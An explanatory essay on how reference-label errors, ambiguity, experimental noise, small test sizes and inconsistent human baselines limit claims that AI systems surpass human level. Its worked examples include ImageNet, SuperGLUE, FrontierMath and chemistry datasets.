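# Label noise and experimental error as limits on measuring AI progress beyond human level

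## What does it mean to score above human level?

Researchers track the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with tests. They collect photographs, recordings, sentences or molecules, write down an answer for each, and count how often a system gives the same answer. People take the same test, or part of it, and their score defines "human level". Since about 2015, developers have announced on this basis that image classifiers, speech recognisers, translation programs and language models had outperformed people.

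The people who supply a benchmark's answers make mistakes. These mistakes mattered little when systems were poor. A program that misread one photograph in three was plainly worse than one that misread one in ten, even if a few labels were wrong. Once a system's error rate is close to the answer key's, it is much less clear what a higher score means.

If a hired worker types the name of the animal in each of 100 photographs, those names are the *reference*, the answers used to score a system. The reference is also called "ground truth" or the "gold standard", though both terms overstate its reliability. In other tasks, it may come from a transcriber, a translator, a panel of doctors or a laboratory instrument. If the worker typed "dog" for five photographs of wolves, each of those photographs is a *reference error*, an item on which the reference is wrong.

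A system's *measured accuracy* is the share of photographs on which it agrees with the reference, and its *true accuracy* is the share on which it is right. A system that recognises every animal has a true accuracy of 100% but a measured accuracy of 95%, because it answers "wolf" for five photographs that the reference wrongly labels "dog". A system that mistakes wolves for dogs but recognises every other animal has a true accuracy of 95% and a measured accuracy of 100%, so the test ranks it above the system that makes no mistakes.

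Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, draw this distinction in statistical terms. They call true accuracy "oracle accuracy", meaning agreement with an infallible source that nobody can consult. They complain that on many benchmarks (standard public tests), people have confused it with agreement with human labels. Hiring more labelers and taking a vote usually improves the labels but doesn't guarantee that they are correct, since two people who agree may both be unable to tell a wolf from a dog.

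### What comes between a score and an ability

Reference errors are common enough to matter. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and estimates that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the reference answers for several tests of natural-language understanding (NLU). One item gives a news story about an art collector who died at 81 and asks how old he was. The reference accepts "at the age of 81" and "80 years old" but rejects "81", a set of answers nobody could arrive at by reading well.

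*Ambiguity* is a different problem. An item is ambiguous when more than one answer is defensible, so no single reference answer can be right. If one of the photographs shows a cat and a dog on the same sofa and the worker has typed "cat", a system that answers "dog" loses a point without having made a mistake, and its true accuracy on that photograph has no clear value. At a Danish conference in 2022, researchers gave 25 participants six items from a published test that asks whether a word has the same sense in two phrases. When asked to compare "line" in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", 11 said the sense was the same and 14 said it was different; the reference answer is that it is the same. The votes published by Declerck and colleagues show that the majority disagreed with the reference on three of the six items. Six items are too few to show how common such cases are, but another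 vote on "line" would do little to settle which answer is right.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating all variation in human labels as noise, because people also differ when a task is subjective or has several plausible answers. Telling this apart from carelessness takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a set of items about whether one sentence follows from another, annotators explained each label they gave, and judgements of whether the explanations were valid were used to identify errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows that the error rate also depends on what the answers are judged against. Annotators made more errors on ambiguous items when judged against the group's consensus, but fewer when judged against their own assessment of their answers, with the odds of an error about a third lower. On such items, people seem to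 depart from the consensus without thinking their answers are wrong.

Reference values measured in a laboratory have *experimental uncertainty*, the spread between repeated measurements of the same quantity. *SC3* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how well substances dissolve, compares independent measurements of the same substance in the same solvent at the same temperature. They differ on average by about 0.11 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of roughly 1.3. The spread is much smaller in dimethylformamide, a common solvent (0.029), and largest in water. A prediction that differs from the recorded value by less than this spread may be as good as a second measurement.

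Chance also affects the score, since another 100 photographs would have given a somewhat different one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the score) is then the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p at 0.95 and n at 100, this is 2.2 percentage points, so systems that score 94 and 96 could easily change places on a new set of questions. On HumanEval, a well-known programming test with 164 questions, a score of about 85% has a standard error of nearly 3 points. If two systems have answered the same questions, Miller advises comparing them question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and that shared part of the chance error cancels.

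The formula is unreliable near the top of the scale, where claims of exceeding human performance arise. For a system that scores 100 out of 100, it gives a standard error of zero, as if luck could not have affected the score. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which is a result about large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the theorem for language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends Bayesian intervals and other methods designed for small samples.

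A larger test reduces random error in a system's score but doesn't correct mistakes in the reference labels. If a worker labels 10,000 photographs and still gets five in every hundred wrong, the score precisely estimates how often the system agrees with that worker, rather than how often it is correct.

### Human level is a measurement too

Suppose a visitor scores 91 on the photograph test and a system scores 95. Whether the system has passed "human level" depends on who the visitor is and how she was tested. She may have had only two seconds for each picture, or not been told whether to write "dog" or the name of the breed. A *human baseline* is the score that particular people got on a test under particular conditions, and changing either can change the score a lot.

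Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured such a baseline for GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks. They gave paid online workers 20 practice examples for each task, had them label up to 500 test items, and counted the majority answer of five workers as the human answer. People averaged 87.1, and the best system at the time averaged 83.9. But on one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, the systems beat the workers by more than 12 points. Nangia and Bowman could not write short instructions that matched the reference labels, but BERT, one of the systems, could learn the labelling rules from the 364,000 labelled pairs it trained on. When they retrained it on only 1,000 pairs, it scored below the workers, so a good part of its lead had come from learning these unwritten rules.

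Their other comparisons support the same conclusion. On items where all five workers agreed, which leaves out most of the cases with unclear rules, the human average rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. Expertise also mattered. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, the online workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3.

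Declerck and colleagues examined the human baselines of SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, on which the best systems beat people in six of ten tasks. In seven of the ten, people had answered only part of the test that the systems took. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions and scored 89.0, while the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. By Miller's formula, a score of 89 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so the "superhuman" margin of 3.4 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of the human score. Pay also varied, from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay produced careless work, which is plausible, but they ran no experiment to test it.

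The rule for combining people's answers can make a human baseline too high or too low. In SQuAD 1.1, a reading test, the human score came from checking one worker's answer against the others' answers, which probably makes people look worse than they are. Most SuperGLUE tasks took the majority vote of five workers. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people share many of their mistakes, so voting helps less than this, but a vote of five still sets too high a bar for a claim about one ordinary person. *SuperGLUE* (2019) also describes a screening step that admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in training.

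Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman. They add that, without a fair comparison, nobody could claim that people were still better either. For the same reason, beating the same human baselines is not real evidence that a newer model is superhuman.

The time and tools people are given matter most when the questions are hard. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that range from undergraduate to research level. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which about forty strong undergraduates and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. The AI system o4-mini-medium solved 22%, which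 is above human level by the first measure but below it by the second. The full collection has a larger share of easier problems, and adjusting for this raises the two human figures to about 30% and 52%. But the same adjustment predicts that o4-mini-medium would score 37% on the full collection, when it had actually scored 19%, and Epoch AI acknowledges doubts about the method. People might also have done much better with more time.

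Two recent proposals for reporting standards would at least make such choices public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to disclose recruitment methods that could bias the human sample and any important differences between the tests that people and the AI took. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks which people took part, under what conditions, and how the reference was validated.

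Protein structure prediction has no human baseline, and predictions are compared with laboratory results instead. CASP, a recurring experiment in which research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the shape that experimenters found. According to its organisers, when a prediction scores above 90, its remaining differences from the experimental shape are of the size to expect from experimental artefacts and errors, or from other shapes that the same protein can readily take. Experimental uncertainty and ambiguity therefore limit measurement in this field too.

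### Unobservable gains and unreal gains

In the example of the 100 photographs, the reference labels five wolves as dogs. Consider a system that names the other 95 animals correctly but misidentifies the wolves. Its answers for those five pictures determine both its accuracy against the reference and its true accuracy.

| Answer under the five wolves | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
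| "fox" | 95% | 95% |
| "wolf" | 100% | 95% |
| "dog" | 95% | 100% |

If a system switches from writing "fox" to writing "wolf", it has improved, but its score stays the same. This is an *unobservable gain*. If it switches from "fox" to "dog", it has learned to reproduce the reference's errors. Its score rises by five points although it is no better at identifying animals, so this is an *unreal gain*. In the worst case, a system switches from "dog" to "wolf" and its score falls even though it has improved.

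In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that unobservable gains will become normal wherever human judgement supplies the reference. In chess, for example, grandmasters could have graded programs' moves in 1970, and their grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s this method would have failed, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess programs can still be compared by playing them against one another, since no expert is needed to judge who won. Medical diagnosis has no equivalent test. If a system finds a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one, the finding is scored as a false alarm against a reference made by doctors, and the mistake is discovered only if someone checks on the patient a year later. Manheim offers this as a thought experiment and cites no actual case.

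A score can rise for several reasons without the system improving. A developer who tries many versions of a system and reports the best will tend to pick one that got lucky on the test. Test answers can also leak into the training data. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which describes a system for predicting solubility, advises caution when a model's typical error is smaller than the experimental noise. The measurements in the data set may be cleaner than usual, but the model may also have seen the answers, or the training and test data may share the same experimental errors.

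Xu and colleagues give a condition under which measured accuracy can serve as a lower bound on true accuracy. Where the reference is wrong, the system must be more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. A system that writes "wolf" meets this condition, unlike one that writes "dog". A researcher cannot tell from the score alone which system she has, so she must recheck the five photographs using something better than the original labels.

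## How do errors in the reference limit and distort a score?

Three quantities determine how a flawed reference affects a score. Let *e* be the share of items on which the reference is wrong, and let *a* be the system's accuracy on the other items. Let *m* be the chance that the system gives the same wrong answer as the reference on a mislabelled item. In the photograph test, *e* is 5%, and *m* is the share of the five wolves that the system calls dogs.

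Correctly labelled items make up a share 1 − e of the test, and the system gets a point for a fraction a of them. On the mislabelled items, it gets a point only when it repeats the mistake. Adding the two parts gives:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + e·m

The formula assumes that every item has exactly one right answer, so it doesn't cover ambiguous items.

### The noise ceiling

A system that makes no mistakes has a = 100% and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. This score is the *noise ceiling*. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the noise ceiling is 95%. Since a cannot exceed 100%, a system can score higher only if m is above zero, which means it repeats some of the reference's mistakes. A system that scores 97% on this test must have repeated at least 40% of them, because it gained at least two of the five percentage points that an errorless system would lose.

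An error share of 5% is realistic. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives roughly this figure for real-world datasets, citing earlier studies. For a particular test, though, e is itself an estimate and may be too low. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) uses a trained model to count suspicious labels. On two collections of small images with randomly corrupted labels, this method found 78–98% of the true share of errors. When the errors were human mistakes, it found only 43–73% on one collection and 33–46% on the other, probably because human mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn along with the right answers. If such a count found half of the mistakes in a test with 5% reference errors, the ceiling would appear to be 97.5% instead of 95%. A system that scored 96% would seem safely below the ceiling,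 although it must have reproduced some of the errors.

On a test with two possible answers, a system that is wrong about a mislabelled item always agrees with the reference. If the system is equally accurate on correctly labelled and mislabelled items, m is 1 − a, and the formula becomes a(1 − 2e) + e. Each additional point of true accuracy then adds 1 − 2e points to the score, which is 0.9 points when e is 5% and zero when half of the labels are wrong. With many possible answers, a system can also give a wrong answer that differs from the wrong label, like the one that wrote "fox", so m can be close to zero.

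Suppose a system with m = 0 reduces its true error rate from 4% to 1% on a test with many possible answers and 5% reference errors. Its measured error rate falls only from 8.8% to 5.95%, so it seems to have eliminated about a third of its mistakes when it has actually eliminated three quarters. Its score still rises by 2.85 points, nearly as much as the true gain of 3. As long as m stays the same, reference errors reduce the measured absolute gain only slightly, even close to the ceiling. They mainly make the remaining room for improvement look larger than it is.

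Comparisons become much less reliable when m differs. If 5% of the items are mislabelled, a person who is right on 97% of the correctly labelled items and never repeats a reference error scores 0.97 × 0.95, or 92.15%. A system that is right on only 95% of those items but repeats 60% of the reference errors scores 93.25%, so it appears to have passed human level by about a point. But the system can be right on at most 40% of the mislabelled items, so its true accuracy over the whole test is at most 92.25%. The person's true accuracy is 97% if she is as good on the mislabelled items as on the rest.

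Both scores in this example are below the noise ceiling of 95%, so a score under the ceiling can still be inflated by repeated reference mistakes. At e = 5%, repeating another 19% of the reference's mistakes raises a score as much as one more point of accuracy on the correctly labelled items. A system is most likely to learn these mistakes when the same people, following the same habits, labelled both the training data and the test. Random typing slips are much harder to learn because they have less of a pattern.

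The same arithmetic explains Xu and colleagues' condition for treating measured accuracy as a lower bound. If the system is right on a share t of the mislabelled items, measured accuracy minus true accuracy is e(m − t), so measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy only if m is larger than t.

### Measurements on a continuous scale

Laboratory measurements are usually off by some amount rather than right or wrong. Suppose the experimental error has a standard deviation of s and the model's own error has a standard deviation of p. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the typical gap between prediction and measurement is √(s² + p²). Even a perfect model, with p = 0, would typically miss the recorded values by s.

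Here the score flattens near the limit. If the experimental error is 1 unit, a model that halves its own error from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the gap only from 1.12 to 1.03. Squaring the errors also gives the worst measurements a disproportionate influence on the limit.

Many studies report the correlation between predictions and measurements rather than the gap between them. The limit on this score depends on the *reliability* of the data, which is the share of the variation in the recorded values that reflects real differences between the substances. If the reliability is 0.79, two independent sets of measurements correlate at 0.79, while a perfect prediction correlates with either set at √0.79, or 0.89. With the same experimental error, data that span a wider range of values are more reliable, because the error makes up a smaller share of the variation.

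Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, estimated such limits for nine datasets from drug, molecular and materials research. To find the limit for an errorless model, they added random noise as large as the estimated experimental error to the recorded values and computed how well the noisy values matched the originals. They also computed a "realistic" limit for a model whose own error is as large as the experimental error. For a dataset on how strongly compounds bind to the enzyme BACE-1, the experimental error is about 0.69 on a logarithmic scale. Measured against the recorded values, an errorless model would have a typical error of 0.69 and a realistic one 0.98, while the best published model had 1.32.

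Models still have room to improve on this dataset. The table shows the four cases where a published model reached or passed one of the limits, and a solubility dataset where none did. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above an inactive one. r² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published model | Limit for an errorless model | Realistic limit |
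|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE, active or inactive | ROC-AUC (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.84 | not defined |
| Caco-2, passage through a layer of cells | mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Rzepiela, passage through an artificial membrane | r² (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig, reaction yields | r² (higher is better) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| AqSolDB, solubility in water | mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

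Crusius and colleagues suggest that the models above the limits may be fitting noise. Memorising random errors in the training data would not be enough to pass a limit, because the test data contain new random errors. A model could pass the estimated limit through leaked answers, errors shared by the training and test data, lucky selection or an overestimate of the noise. The Rzepiela result, for example, comes from a random split into training and test sets. Many of the molecules share one of 48 basic structures, so similar molecules may be in both sets. A lead of 0.01 is also too small to mean much.

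The Caco-2 result is harder to dismiss. The error estimate of 0.42 comes from a study that compared laboratories, and it may be too large for this collection. If the true experimental error were 0.34, a perfect model would have a mean absolute error of about 0.27, which is what the published model achieved. Since no one expects that model to be perfect, the experimental error would have to be smaller still, or something else must have lowered the model's error. The correlation limits are probably slightly too high, because Crusius and colleagues added noise to values that already contained it.

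A larger dataset doesn't raise these limits. In the simulations, it only made them more precise. Crusius and colleagues recommend using the least noisy measurements as the test set, which would raise the limits.

### Is agreement between annotators the ceiling?

Researchers often don't know how many reference labels are wrong, but they know how often two people gave the same label. Many have treated this *inter-annotator agreement* as the noise ceiling. They reason that if two people agree on only 80% of items, a system cannot be expected to agree with either of them more often.

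Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the belief that machines can't perform better than the level at which human annotators agree. They found six explicit statements of it, some by prominent researchers in language processing, but none cited a source. A professional search service found no source either. Xu and colleagues also describe it as a claim that people make without proof.

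Boguslav and Cohen then collected six papers in which a total of 20 systems scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.84. In one competition on clinical notes, a few systems even exceeded the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who made the final decisions. However, the search looked specifically for exceptions, and some papers may have used different measures for people and systems. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results are not just noise, because systems scored higher where annotators agreed more. This is weak evidence, as easy tasks would produce the same pattern. Still, even one genuine exception would show that agreement is not a strict ceiling.

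There are exceptions because both people's mistakes affect how often they agree with each other, while only one person's mistakes affect how often that person agrees with a perfect system. For example, suppose two people each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect system agrees with either person on 90%.

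The difference has a known maximum, which *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) connects to a 1967 result by Cover and Hart. Two independent labels for the same item disagree at most twice as often as the best possible classifier is wrong. For continuous measurements, the corresponding factor is √2, which is why the two BACE limits above are 0.69 and 0.98. The paper also computes limits for datasets without repeated labels, by treating similar inputs as if they were the same. Those limits depend on how similar two inputs must be, as well as on the data.

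Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can score. Two simulated annotators answered yes or no to each item, with a probability that depended on a single number describing the item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learned from the training labels. The simulation measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" items found. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.16 between the annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

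A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other because it is consistent. If two annotators each independently have a 70% chance of answering "yes" to an item, they give the same answer 58% of the time. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with each of them 70% of the time.

An agreement of 0.16 is far lower than most projects would accept, so Richie and colleagues varied the conditions. They made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds for saying "yes", withheld some relevant information from the model, and made the model's answers partly random. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model's answers were partly random. In the eighth, very consistent annotators with identical thresholds relied on information that the model lacked. Richie and colleagues suspect that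 human agreement looked like a ceiling because early systems missed so much relevant information that they rarely reached it.

The simulation is enough to refute a strict limit, because that takes only one valid counterexample. It doesn't show that a system that beats the agreement rate has higher true accuracy than people. The agreement rate also isn't a safe lower estimate of the noise ceiling, because it can be higher than the ceiling. For example, two people trained from the same manual may agree on 98% of the photographs while both calling the same five wolves dogs, and the noise ceiling is still 95%.

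The mistaken belief that a test can't measure improvement beyond the level of human agreement has also influenced which tests researchers build. In 2015, researchers built SimLex-999, a new test of word similarity, partly because systems had reached that level on older tests. Richie and colleagues point out that the older tests may still have been able to measure improvement.

### Estimating the lowest possible error from split votes

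When each item has many labels, the split between them gives a better estimate. Statisticians call the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve the *Bayes error*. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it for tasks with two answers without training a classifier or looking at the items. If 45 of 50 people say a picture shows an animal, the best possible answer is "animal", and it will disagree with a randomly chosen person 10% of the time. If c is the share of people who chose one of the answers (a *soft label*), the estimate is the average, over all items, of the smaller of c and 1 − c.

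Ishida and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a test of 10,000 small pictures, each with about 50 labels collected by other researchers. They grouped its ten classes into two in four ways, for example animals against artefacts. In all four cases, a classifier called the Vision Transformer had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. They suspected that it had adapted too closely to the test, so they tested it on a version without pictures that duplicated training images, and then on a new set of pictures. Its error rate rose but remained below the estimate.

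The explanation was how people had labelled the pictures. The original labels came largely from search terms for full-size images, which were later reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The 50 people saw the reduced versions and were less certain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from those 50 people, its error was about equal to the estimated minimum or slightly higher. A noise ceiling therefore applies only to labels made in the same way as those used to estimate it.

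Soft labels also cannot reveal a mistake that everybody makes. If all 50 people call a wolf a dog, the picture adds nothing to the estimated Bayes error. The Bayes error here is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when scored against the labelers' answers, which may differ from the lowest it could achieve when scored against the truth.

Too few labels make the estimate of the minimum error too low on average. If people divide evenly on a picture, the true minimum is 50%. Two labelers will agree half of the time, giving an estimate of 0%, and disagree the other half, giving 50%, so the average estimate is 25%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias shrinks quickly as labels are added when most items are clear. For CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per picture, the proven limit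 on the bias is 0.28 percentage points, compared with more than 55 under the earlier guarantee.

Collecting 50 labels per item is expensive, and in medicine it may be more practical to ask a doctor how confident she is. Her confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the patients to whom she gives an 80% chance of disease have it. Ushio and colleagues show that good calibration alone doesn't guarantee a sound estimate of the best accuracy any test could reach. If half of all patients are ill, a doctor who gives everyone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her answers would imply that no test could do better than a coin toss. Ushio and colleagues also prove that a standard correction called isotonic calibration gives a sound estimate with enough data, provided that the original confidence values rank the cases correctly.

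Error rates can also mislead when a condition is rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a program that calls everyone healthy has an error rate of only 1%. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) therefore extends the approach to AUC, described above, and to the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates among the ill and the healthy. It also mentions recent work that uses such limits to detect contamination, the leaking of test answers into training data. A score above the limit is a reason to look for leaks, though the limit itself may be wrong, as CIFAR-10 shows. Researchers can also estimate accuracy when they have no trustworthy reference.

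### Why the last points need large tests

The formulas so far leave out chance. By Miller's formula, a score of 94% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.75 points, so a one-point difference between two systems could easily be due to chance. Scores also vary between training runs, and *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports this spread separately from the standard error on its 1,065 test items.

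The closer a system comes to perfection, the more items it takes to confirm an improvement. Suppose researchers test two systems on separate random samples and want the difference in scores to be twice its standard error. With a perfect reference, they need about 220 items per system to distinguish a 10% error rate from 5%, but about 2,400 to distinguish 1% from 0.5%.

Reference errors greatly increase the number of items needed to tell two systems apart. If 5% of the labels are wrong and neither system repeats the mistakes, distinguishing 1% true errors from 0.5% takes about 19,000 items per system. The systems score 94.05% and 94.53%, and the mislabelled items add chance variation that makes this small difference harder to detect. Comparing the systems item by item, as Miller advises, removes the need for most of the extra items, because both systems lose the same points to the reference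 errors.

Few datasets come with an estimate of the highest score their labels allow. One exception is the small collection of Tamil telephone speech in *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026), built to teach voice assistants to recognise when a caller has finished speaking. Its first labels followed a simple rule based on how transcribers had divided the conversations. A person who listened without seeing the labels agreed with only 44.4% of the "unfinished" labels on pauses within a transcribed segment. The rule had effectively marked whether the speaker intended to continue, while the listener had judged whether the sentence was complete.

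Santhoshkumar relabelled the collection with a language model that could process audio. The model's labels agreed with the listener's on 97.5% of 197 clips. He estimated that the new test labels were correct 99.3% of the time where they matched the old ones and 93.5% of the time where they differed. Weighting these figures by their shares of the test set gives a ceiling of 97.1%, and he warns that a score much above it would mean agreement with the labeller's mistakes. He also states that the estimate rests on one listener and those 197 clips, which leaves a standard error of roughly one point. His best model scored 86.13%, so it would have ample room to improve even if the ceiling were several points lower. Variation in training was the more immediate limit, since three runs with identical settings differed by up to 0.87 points.

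## How far past people did image classifiers go on ImageNet?

Researchers have relabelled the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, several times. This makes it one of the best cases for seeing how errors in the reference labels affected a famous claim that machines had passed human level.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs from the internet, sorted under more than 20,000 nouns. From 2010 to 2017, research groups competed each year to classify photographs from a subset with 1,000 classes, such as "cowboy boot" and "school bus". From 2012, the classes included 120 breeds of dog. The subset has about 1.28 million training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so later studies mostly test on the validation photographs.

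Each ImageNet label is the search term that found the photograph, which online workers then checked. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers typed the name of each class into several image search engines and collected the results. Workers saw the definition of the class beside the candidate photographs and marked those that contained the object. A photograph stayed in the collection if enough workers accepted it, and difficult classes such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes. Nobody labelled a photograph by choosing among the 1,000 classes.

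This method can cause both reference errors and ambiguity. A worker asked whether a picture shows a quill may say yes without thinking of a feather boa, another of the 1,000 classes. A picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse gets only one label, determined by the search that found it. Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless estimated that 99.7% of the labels were right. When they checked 1,500 test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels.

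A system's *top-1 accuracy* is the share of photographs on which its single best guess matches the label. The competition allowed five guesses, and the *top-5 error* is the share of photographs on which none of the five matches. With five guesses, a system can name the monitor, the keyboard and the mouse, so ambiguity adds little to its error. It can also name both the correct dog breed and the breed that the workers probably mistook it for. The noise ceiling of 1 − e assumes one answer per item, so it applies to top-1 accuracy but not to top-5.

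### The 5.1% human error rate

GoogLeNet, Google's winning program in 2014, had a top-5 error of 6.7%. To find out how well people would do, Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford researcher and one of Russakovsky's co-authors, built a web page that showed each photograph beside the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each class. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs.

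A second person practised on only 100 photographs, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of the mistakes happened because the annotator had not thought of the right class. If this person had set the human baseline, programs would have passed it by 2014 at the latest, instead of in 2015, when they passed the baseline set by Karpathy.

Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 28 of Karpathy's mistakes to fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and 18 to his not knowing that a class was on the list. Without those 18, his error would have been about 3.9%. Of the 204 photographs that both people labelled, only five were misclassified by both, and two of those had wrong ImageNet labels. GoogLeNet and Karpathy mostly failed on different photographs, and only 30 of the 1,500 were misclassified by both. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, accounted for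 about a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes and none of Karpathy's.

In early 2015, Microsoft announced that its system was the first to surpass people on this task, with an error rate of 4.94%. Google reported 4.8% soon afterwards. The human error rate of 5.1% was Karpathy's on 1,500 photographs, and by Miller's formula it has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points was less than a third of that, so Karpathy could easily have done better than the system on another 1,500 photographs.

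The next winners of the competition beat the human error rate by too much for sampling error to explain. ResNet reached an error of 3.57% later in 2015 and SENet reached 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. But the human error rate of about 5% still came from a single annotator, who sometimes forgot which classes existed. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives it as the error of "a trained human" without mentioning either limitation.

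### Five people instead of one

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year on a fairer comparison of people and models, reported in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Three experts first reviewed the answers that about 70 models had given for 20,000 of the validation photographs and decided which were correct. Roughly a fifth of these photographs had more than one valid class. The experts did the same for photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection made in a similar way. Five trained people then classified photographs among all 1,000 classes, and an answer counted as correct if it named any valid class.

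On this test, only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 object classes, which exclude animals and other organisms, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model. ICML (2020), the conference where the study appeared, posted an earlier summary of it with the recorded talk. In that summary, the median of the five people was 1.5 points ahead of the best publicly available model.

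Machines matched the best person about five years after the first announcements that they had surpassed people. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Karpathy's test probably favoured machines because it allowed five guesses per photograph. A program ranks all 1,000 classes anyway, so four extra guesses take it no more work, whereas a person has to think of each one. The people in the later study had also trained more thoroughly.

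### Relabelling the photographs

Shankar and colleagues wanted to compare people with machines, whereas Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) asked in *Are we done with ImageNet?* whether the machines' continuing progress on the original labels was real. They made new labels for the whole validation set, which they called ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They used six models to propose an average of 7.4 classes per photograph, always including the original label. When the models all agreed with the original label, which happened for about half of the photographs, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. For the other 24,889, five online workers said whether each proposed class was present. A statistical method then combined the answers, giving less weight to workers who seemed to make more mistakes. The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The researchers discarded the other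 3,163 photographs, which had no label left.

They then scored models from the past decade against both sets of labels. Each additional point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The stronger models were still improving, but only about half as fast as their gains on the original labels would indicate.

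The original labels can also be scored against ReaL, as if they were another model's predictions. They were valid on 90.02% of the photographs, while two classifiers, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored 90.55% and 90.54%. These two models therefore predicted the new workers' judgement slightly better than the original labels did. However, if all the models made the same mistake as the original label, nobody looked at the photograph, and the mistake stayed in ReaL.

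*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used an algorithm to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation labels as likely errors. Five workers looked at each flagged photograph, and they confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the set. In 597 of these, most workers saw both the original class and the one the algorithm suggested, so the labels are ambiguous rather than reference errors in the sense used here. Without them, the share is 4.6%. The algorithm could also have missed many errors, since it looks for labels that are implausible given a model's predictions.

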